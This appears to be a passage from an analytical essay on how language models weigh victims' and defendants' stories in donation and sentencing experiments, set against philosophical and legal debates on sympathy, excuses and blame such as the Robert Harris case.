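The average combines effects in opposite directions. Kimi K2.5 gave the child $1.18 more, and GPT-OSS-120B gave $1.60 more. GPT-5.2 gave the child 68 cents less, and DeepSeek-R1 gave 30 cents less. Raiyan concludes that training models to be helpful strengthens the effect and that specialized reasoning models reverse it. The claim about reasoning models fits DeepSeek-R1 but not GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons before it answers. The claim about helpfulness training rests partly on Llama 3 70B, whose effect rose from 0.47 to 1.38 standard deviations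 after instruction training. In dollars, the gap rose only from $0.86 to $0.99. The effect in standard deviations grew mostly because the trained model's answers varied much less.

The instructions mattered more consistently. In another experiment, Raiyan varied how the models had to reason before donating.

| Instruction | Given to one child | Given after statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
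| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | +$0.17 |
| Reason step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | +$0.42 |
| Reason about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | +$0.29 |
| Reason about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 (not significant) |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning more than doubled the gap. Raiyan suspects that each sentence of sympathetic reasoning makes another more likely, though nobody has checked the reasoning for this. The increase resembles Tak and colleagues' result, in which models often responded more strongly to induced anger when they reasoned first. Explaining the effect to the models did not help either, because they gave the child as much as before and gave less in response to the statistics.

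These donation figures can't simply be applied to verdicts. A donor may give $5 to Rokia for any reason or none, but a guilty verdict is a claim about what the defendant did, and a touching description of the victim is not evidence for it. More sympathy for Rokia also leads only to more money, whereas more sympathy for a robbed widow could lead a model to punish the robber more harshly, order compensation, or recommend help for the widow without changing the sentence. Most victims in criminal trials are named, so trials seldom offer the same contrast between named and unnamed victims.

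Fraud is an exception. Suppose Dana takes $900 from one pensioner whom the case file describes at length, or 90 cents from each of a thousand unnamed clients. Dana steals the same total either way, so a model should convict in both cases. The sentence is harder to predict, because losing $900 may hurt a pensioner, while a client is unlikely to miss 90 cents. To test the effect of identifiability alone, an experimenter would have to keep the same single victim and the same loss, and change only whether the file gives her name and a few neutral facts about her. Raiyan's results are a reason to run that test both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

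### American and European cases

Very little of this research varies the victim in an American or European criminal case. Most tests on such cases change the defendant, as Sun and colleagues did with the dentist and the landscaper. In *Bias or Justice?* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka), models sentence defendants of different genders, ethnicities and education levels for theft in Polish cases.

The best-known American result concerns how a defendant writes. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) gave older models, including GPT-4, a murderer's words in either African American English or standard American English, so the prompts did not have to mention race. According to Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, the models chose death over life in prison about 28 percent of the time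 for African American English and 23 percent for standard American English. This may be compatible with the audits in which models favour minorities, because a model that has learned to avoid bias when it sees the word "Black" may still be biased by dialect. An audit that only inserts a racial label could miss this.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, which has 3,236 usable answers from six models, heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The gap was mostly in scenarios where orientation was prominent, and adding general legal principles to the prompt reduced it but did not remove it. No model mentioned orientation in its explanation, just as the judges in the generals' appeal did not mention the defendant's character. In the Chinese cases, by contrast, four models gave gay or bisexual defendants longer sentences and two gave them shorter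 ones.

*The Same Crime*, an unsigned and undated web page, appears to be the only American-style test that varies the victim's race. Twelve models sentence a man for fatally stabbing another man who had shoved him in a parking lot, and each man can be any of five races. The page reports 30,000 sentences and concludes that every model gives different sentences when only a race changes. Some difference is almost certain even if race has no effect, because two averages of random answers are rarely identical. If the sentences are spread evenly, each model answered 100 times for each of the 25 pairings, and chance alone would put the highest and lowest of the 25 averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The text of the page gives no figures to compare with that, and the test uses only one killing.

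There seem to be no tests of the victim's age or likeability. For race, mid-range killings like McCleskey's would be a good starting point. A researcher could write a hundred such cases and change the victim's race in each, sometimes with a stated label and sometimes only with a name. Rerunning the unchanged texts would show how much the verdicts vary by chance. A second set could keep race fixed and have a neighbour call the victim either generous or unfriendly. If the killer did not know the victim and the neighbour says nothing about the crime, any consistent difference in guilty verdicts would be hard to defend.

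## When responding to sympathy is right and when it is bias

A verdict that depends on whether the neighbours liked the victim is easy to call biased, but it is harder to say whether a terrible childhood makes a killer less blameworthy. Courts may consider such a childhood at sentencing and mostly keep it out of the verdict, but they don't rule on moral blame, and philosophers have argued about the question for decades. While they disagree, nobody can simply mark a language model wrong for blaming a killer less after reading that she went hungry as a child, or for blaming her just as much.

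### Robert Harris

In 1978, Robert Harris and his brother wanted a car for a bank robbery in California. They kidnapped two teenagers, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, who had stopped to buy lunch, and took their car. Harris promised that the boys would not be hurt, then shot them both. Afterwards he laughed about it and ate one of their hamburgers.

Agule's *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers* describes Harris's early life alongside the murders. His father attacked his pregnant mother, and Harris was born months premature. His father later beat him with a bamboo cane, and would load a gun and tell him to run. His mother abandoned him at 14. He spent most of his early teens in custody, where he was raped several times and twice attempted suicide.

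*Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (Watson, 1987) made the case famous among philosophers. Watson described his own reaction to it as "ambivalence". Pete Wilson, the governor who refused Harris clemency, also spoke of great compassion for "Robert Harris the child", but both men still blamed the adult. Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will XI*, quote Watson's description of a reader's reaction as "No wonder!" rather than "It had to be!" The childhood makes Harris easier to understand, but it doesn't make the murders look inevitable.

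### Ill will and excuses

Watson was testing a theory of blame that Strawson set out in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson starts from the feelings involved in blaming, such as resentment and indignation, and treats them as responses to the goodwill or ill will people show one another. If a stranger steps on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent him only if he showed contempt.

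Excuses change how we see the person's will. Some show that he meant no harm, because somebody pushed him, he didn't know what would happen, or he acted under terrible duress. Others show that he is not, at least for now, someone to resent in the ordinary way, because he is a small child, for example, or psychotic. Strawson argues that the practice of blaming contains all the standards it needs. By those standards, the fact that earlier events caused an action does not by itself excuse it, so we can blame people without first settling whether the universe is deterministic.

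The creditor's threat to Dana's son fits this account well, because a woman who steals to protect her child shows no contempt for her employer. Her childhood doesn't fit, and neither does Harris's. Harris plainly showed ill will, and he could plan a complicated crime and knew that others would condemn it. Watson tried to extend the theory by treating blame as a kind of address, which is pointless if the other person can't understand it. But Holton objects that whether Harris can understand depends on what he is like now, so how he became that way should make no difference. The theory is weakest here, because Harris's past does make a difference to most readers.

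Smith, in *Gary Watson*, also thinks that Strawson gets the order of explanation wrong. For Strawson, people are responsible when the practice makes it correct to hold them responsible. Smith holds that it is correct to hold people responsible when they really are, meaning that they had the capacity to control themselves and failed to use it. This matters for judging a language model because a model trained on human writing may closely reproduce how humans blame, including their mistakes. On Smith's view, we can identify those mistakes by asking whether the wrongdoer had the capacity for self-control, then checking whether the model's blame matches the answer.

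Agule proposes that blame and sympathy are both fitting responses to Harris, and that they conflict because they incline us to treat him in different ways. On this view, his childhood may not change how blameworthy he is. Agule contrasts this with theories on which an awful past damages a person's present abilities, deprives him of a normal moral education, or is the true source of his crimes. Any of these would give a single answer once we had the right theory and enough evidence, yet our discomfort persists. That discomfort isn't conclusive evidence against them, since people often still feel torn about questions that have one right answer. An experimenter could easily try the proposal on a model by asking separately how much blame and how much sympathy Dana deserves, because a single score can't show whether the hungry childhood lowered the blame or only added pity.

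### A defence of deprivation

In *Rotten Social Background*, Delgado (1985) asked whether any jurisdiction should recognize poverty or deprivation alone as a defence. None did at the time. The title is a trial judge's phrase from the case of a man named Alexander, who had shot someone for using a racial slur.

One version treats severe deprivation as an excuse. It rests on the premises that deprivation strongly contributes to crime, that the law should punish people only for voluntary acts, and that a bad enough background can make an act involuntary. The defendant would have to show that the background led to a condition the law already excuses, such as being unable to control one's conduct. Delgado's example is a Black man named Banks, who grew up poor and resolved never to live on state support. When he couldn't find work or pay for his family's medical care, he tried to rob a bank. His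 lawyers successfully argued that the pressure had caused a "severe transient situational disturbance".

Another version treats the crime as justified. If a society does violence to people by leaving them in misery it could prevent, they may have a right to resist. Delgado acknowledges that resistance must be necessary and proportionate, which rules out shooting a man for a slur, and that the victims of crime are often poor themselves. Someone who steals a neighbour's welfare cheque may owe the state little, but still wrongs the neighbour.

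Delgado also considers whether a society that has denied someone its benefits loses the right to punish them. That argument is about who may punish Dana and could be sound even if she is guilty and fully to blame, so it gives a model no reason to answer "not guilty".

The excuse is the most promising of the three, but it faces a dilemma. Delgado concedes that very many people live in such conditions and that a broad defence would be politically hopeless, so he keeps his proposals narrow. But if defendants have to prove that they lost control at the time of the crime, the loss of control excuses them, and the deprivation is only evidence for it. Without that requirement, the defence would also cover people who could have held back and chose not to.

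### "A tragedy, not a defense"

The law professor Stephen Morse has opposed such defences since the 1970s. In *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994), he calls it the fundamental error of forensic psychiatry to think that explaining what caused an act excuses it. For example, a writer may switch on a lamp because the room is getting dark, but nobody forced her to do it, and she could have sat in the dark. If having a cause were enough to excuse an act, everybody would have an excuse for everything, because all behaviour has causes.

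Morse thinks people deserve an excuse when they are incapable of acting rationally, through no fault of their own, or when they face a choice so hard that nobody could fairly expect them to do otherwise. The cause of the incapacity makes no difference. A man with a brain tumour who acts rationally and intentionally is responsible, even if the tumour influenced him, while a man who can't reason is not responsible, even if he has no detectable illness. Children escape blame because they are not yet fully rational, though their behaviour has no more causes than an adult's.

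Morse (2011) replies directly to Delgado in *Severe Environmental Deprivation (aka RSB)*, concluding that deprivation is a tragedy but should not by itself excuse a crime or even mitigate it. Morse adds that criminal defences are the wrong way to fix social problems. On this view, a model that blames Dana less because she went hungry makes the psychiatrists' error, unless the hunger left her less able to reason.

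This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an explanation is enough to excuse a crime. It is less effective against Delgado's narrow excuse, because Morse would also excuse a person who truly couldn't act rationally, and the two disagree mainly about how often poverty does that to people. Morse's argument is weakest where it relies on our existing practices. He says causes can't excuse because then nobody would be responsible, and our moral and legal rules would lose their meaning. Some philosophers accept that conclusion. According to Agule, Derk Pereboom thinks Harris's background was the ultimate source of his crimes and that the same is true of everyone's actions. Refuting Pereboom requires explaining how people can be responsible for actions that come from a character they didn't create.

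### The office bully

Most people reason about a hard life in a way that neither Delgado nor Morse recommends. In *He Never Willed to Have the Will He Has* (2017), Gill and Cerce report six experiments on historicist narratives, which are stories that explain how someone came to have a bad character. In one, participants read about James, a manager who deliberately humiliates his staff. Some also read that his father's abuse had taught him that bullying is how the world works.

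The story reliably reduced how much participants blamed James. Those who read it thought he had been less free in *becoming* a bully, and this accounted for the drop in blame. They still thought him as free to choose how he acted as the other participants did, and how much they thought he had suffered was unrelated to how much they blamed him. Stories about biological causes instead reduced blame by making an offender seem less free to act. The life stories also reduced the wish to hurt the offender out of spite, but not the wish to guide him towards behaving better.

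These results resemble Watson's "No wonder!" more than Delgado's loss of control. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* explains that Gill and Cerce found the same drop in blame with a much less touching story, in which James's parents had spoiled him. If pity caused the drop, it should have been smaller for a spoiled child than for a beaten one.

*Those who ignore the past are doomed…to be heartless* reports that perceived suffering matters for compassion but makes no difference to blame. This need not conflict with Vaughan and Holleran's capital case, in which participants' sympathy for an abused defendant accounted for most of the effect of his childhood. Thinking that a man has suffered is different from feeling for him. The decisions also differed, since a juror choosing between death and prison may draw on both compassion and blame. Gill's group also measures blame largely as anger, while a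 model usually gives a label or a score.

The fact that people reason this way doesn't show that they are right to. Every bully has a history, but participants blamed James more when the story didn't describe his childhood. They took his history into account only when the story drew their attention to it.

People don't give offenders' life stories equal weight in every case. *What do other people think he deserves?* (Gill and Zungu, 2023) reviews experiments in which a life story softened people's judgments less when the offender told it himself, because they expected someone with that much insight to know better. White participants who blamed Black people for racial disparities gave weight to a violent offender's history when he was white but ignored the same history when he was Black. People who had just argued for mercy as a defender were more moved by an offender's history than people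 who had argued for harshness as a prosecutor, even when both groups were later asked for their own opinions.

Gill and Zungu put 520 students in small groups to discuss a double murderer, each with an actor posing as a student. When the actor argued for giving the murderer's history great weight, the students felt less outrage and more compassion, and they said so in private afterwards. When the actor argued for ignoring the history, their reactions didn't change. The actor's encouragement also seems to have altered what the students believed. With a neutral actor, the history mattered to them because the murderer seemed to have had little control over who he became. With an encouraging actor, the murderer also seemed less free at the time of the killings, although the facts were the same. A lawyer who persuades a judge to take a defendant's childhood seriously at sentencing may therefore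 also make the judge doubt the defendant's guilt. A model that decides both guilt and sentence in one conversation could make the same mistake.

### Feeling as a guide

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks a judge should let a defendant's story affect her emotions. In her 1993 essay "Equity and Mercy", she takes from Aristotle the idea that laws are written in general terms and will sometimes fit a particular case badly, so a good judge has to correct them. She takes from Seneca the idea of mercy as an inclination towards the milder punishment. Nussbaum's merciful judge still finds the defendant at fault, but she follows his life as a reader follows a character in a novel, and usually becomes gentler as she sees how much stood in the way of his acting well.

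This suits a sentencing hearing better than a trial, because the finding of fault comes first. Its weak point is the word "usually", since more detail can also make readers less merciful. The details about Harris include the laughter and the hamburger as well as the bamboo cane. A novelist also chooses whose life to tell, and few readers of a novel about Michael Baker's last afternoon would want mercy for his killer.

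In a 1996 article on victim impact statements, the legal scholar Susan Bandes denies that fairness requires a story from each side. She argues that jurors readily feel for a murder victim but find it hard to imagine the defendant's life, so they need to hear his story to judge him as a human being. His story also bears on what he deserves. In her view, the story told by the victim's family mostly invites anger and comparisons of victims' worth, and it can stop jurors from listening to the defendant's.

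In *Payne*, the Supreme Court rejected the legal part of this argument, reasoning that harm is part of the crime. The psychological part is about human jurors and may not hold for other judges, such as language models. When models were given each side of a quarrel separately, many cleared both people. A model that is already reluctant to blame needs less help imagining the accused and may need more help noticing who was hurt. Someone would have to measure which way a model leans before deciding whose story to add.

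Two other writers distrust empathy no matter who receives it. In his 2016 book *Against Empathy*, the psychologist Paul Bloom compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person, usually someone nearby, attractive or similar to us, and neglects everyone else. He cites an experiment by Daniel Batson in which people who imagined the feelings of Sheri, a dying girl, were far more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Bloom adds that empathy with victims can lead to cruelty to offenders. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in a 2011 article, also called "Against Empathy", that we can condemn a wrong without sharing anyone's feelings, as when the victim is unaware of it. He bases moral judgment on emotions such as anger, disgust and guilt instead.

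Prinz's substitutes for empathy look no safer in a courtroom. People angry that one man had escaped punishment went on to judge others more harshly. Bloom's case is better, though narrower than his title suggests. He opposes sharing another person's feelings and recommends compassion directed by reasoning, which Nussbaum's judge could accept. Pity may prompt a judge to ask about Dana's childhood, but it can't settle how many months the answer should take off her sentence, because a better lawyer would make the judge pity her more even though the neglect was the same.

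### Is an unmoved judge a better one?

GPT-4o ignored which of the two generals was sorry when it ruled on them, but the federal judges took this into account. A Washington Post column, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said this contrast showed either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

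The argument for the model is that people in the same legal position should get the same result. If they do, they can also plan around the law, and they gain nothing by being charming or having an eloquent lawyer. This argument is convincing when the rule is clear and sorts cases well, but less so when the rule treats people the same despite differences that matter. That is why the Supreme Court, in *Eddings*, told judges to consider a murderer's upbringing. Consistency also makes mistakes harder to escape. Human judges err in different directions, but if hundreds of courts used one model, every defendant would face the same error, and an appeal to another copy of the model would not correct it.

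The argument for mercy is that no legislature can foresee every case. If Dana puts the $900 back an hour later, a judge who looks only at the definition of theft will miss what most people would notice first. Eric Posner, co-author of *Judge AI*, made a related point in the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School. Law students apply rules as rigidly as the models did, and Posner asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But mercy without a standard tends to go to people the judge finds likable. In the visa case, more judges bent the definition of forgery for a father than for a man working for a cartel.

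Much of this conflict disappears once we specify which decision the model is making. A model is right to ignore remorse in an appeal on a point of law, but if it ignores a deprived childhood when sentencing in England, it fails to apply the guidelines, which list it as a factor. The two sides disagree only where the law is open, as with "reasonable" force or an "unfair" contract term. A model that follows rules has less guidance there, so its rulings reflect its own preferences, as GPT-4o's seem to have done when it enforced contracts against people in hardship.

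In *Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 law article, Volokh argues that we should evaluate a machine judge by its results and not by the process behind them. He is replying to an objection many people would make, that a machine can't be merciful however good its rulings are. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average judges decide the same cases, and experts score the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The experts may include compassion in their scores. If the program wins, Volokh argues, we have the compassionate *judgments* we wanted, whether or not we would call the judge compassionate.

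For the defendant this seems right, because a year less in prison is worth the same whoever grants it. The weakness is that Volokh would score programs on persuasion. He imagines a program that writes the best argument for every possible result and then picks the most persuasive. Experts who read one opinion per case would not see that the program had spared an eloquent thief and jailed an inarticulate one for the same theft, since each opinion might be persuasive on its own. Volokh does want separate tests for prejudice. Those tests would need pairs of cases that differ only in how the story is told, and a program that failed them should lose the contest, however humane its opinions sounded.

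In the same University of Chicago Law School lecture, Posner raised a different worry, about accountability. If a case is so close that a coin toss might as well settle it, Posner wants a person to toss the coin, "so we can argue about it". Better scores for compassion would not provide somebody to hold to account.

### Four questions

When a judgment changes with the story, four questions help to decide whether it should have.

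1. Does the text add a fact, or only tone?
2. Does the fact bear on the question asked?
3. Is the fact supported, or does someone only assert it?
4. Would everyone with that fact get the same treatment, however well they tell it?

In Dana's case, the first two questions lead to the same answers as the law. The added adjectives fail the first question. The creditor's threat can pass both questions when the issue is guilt. Dana's childhood and the widow's distress pass only when the issue is the sentence, and the widow's popularity does not pass for either issue.

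The answer to the third question depends on who is speaking. When an experimenter writes that Dana's parents neglected her, the neglect is true in that story. When Dana says it, the claim helps her, so a model may reasonably give it less weight until it sees supporting evidence, such as a school report or a sister's account.

An experimenter would answer the fourth question by having different people each tell the same fact twice, once fluently and once clumsily. The table applies all four questions to one finding from each kind of experiment on language models.

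| Finding | Fact or tone? | Bears on the question? | Supported? | Same for everyone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' case: GPT-4o ignores a general's remorse when reviewing his conviction | Fact | No | Yes, in the agreed record | Yes, both generals got the same treatment | Right not to change |
| Simulated jury: a juror convicts after a defendant's speech that seems to admit bribery | Fact | Yes, if it admits part of the offence | Yes, he has no motive to invent it | Untested | Probably proper |
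| Retold dispute: models blame the narrator who says "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | Mostly tone | Hardly, for an act that stays the same | Only asserted | Doubtful, since a less confident narrator fared better | Probably bias |
| Added emotion: "feeling remorse" makes an act more acceptable | Fact about the person | Not for rating the act | Stated in the story | Untested | Error about the act, though perhaps fair to the person |
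| Changed identity: most affected models give defendants without savings shorter terms | Fact | Rarely, for a prison term | Stated in the file | No, the effect differs by model | Bias, unless need explains the crime |

The law answers the second question for guilt and sentence, but for blame the answer depends on who is right about Harris. The test can still catch a model that follows no theory at all. If a model blames Dana less because she didn't form her own character, it should also blame her less when doting parents taught her that rules were for other people. If it follows Morse's view, neither childhood should reduce her blame unless it damaged her ability to reason. A model that makes allowances for a hungry childhood but not an indulged one might be following Delgado on what society owes the poor, or it might just be responding to the sadder story. Making her parents rich and miserly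 would help to separate these explanations, because she would still go hungry but society would have no part in it.

The answers can also conflict when the law is settled. In JuryBench's stabbing case, only the woman's speech mentions that her partner came at her with a bottle. That bears on self-defence, so a juror may acquit because of it under the first two questions. But the juror has only her word for it, and a woman who told the same story badly might not be acquitted.

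The burden of proof resolves part of the conflict. In nearly every American state, once there is some evidence of self-defence, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If the woman gives her account as sworn testimony, a juror who thinks the bottle may well have existed should acquit, even if nothing else supports her account. If her speech is only a plea at the end of the trial, it isn't evidence. A federal defendant who pleads duress has to show that the threat was more likely than not real. A juror who finds Dana's unsupported story about a creditor just as believable as the woman's account could therefore still have to convict Dana.

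Resolving the rest of the conflict would take an experiment with four versions of the case. Either only the woman mentions the bottle, or the police also found it broken on the floor. In each case, she describes it either flatly or movingly, in equal detail. Suppose a model convicts her 50 percent of the time when there is only her word and she speaks flatly, and 35 percent when she speaks movingly. When the police found the broken glass, the rates are 22 and 20 percent. Speaking movingly then lowers the conviction rate by 15 points without the glass and by only two with it, so the model is treating eloquence as a substitute for missing evidence. Some of its acquittals may be right, since her word can be enough to raise a doubt. The 15-point difference is still bias, because it benefits only defendants who speak well.
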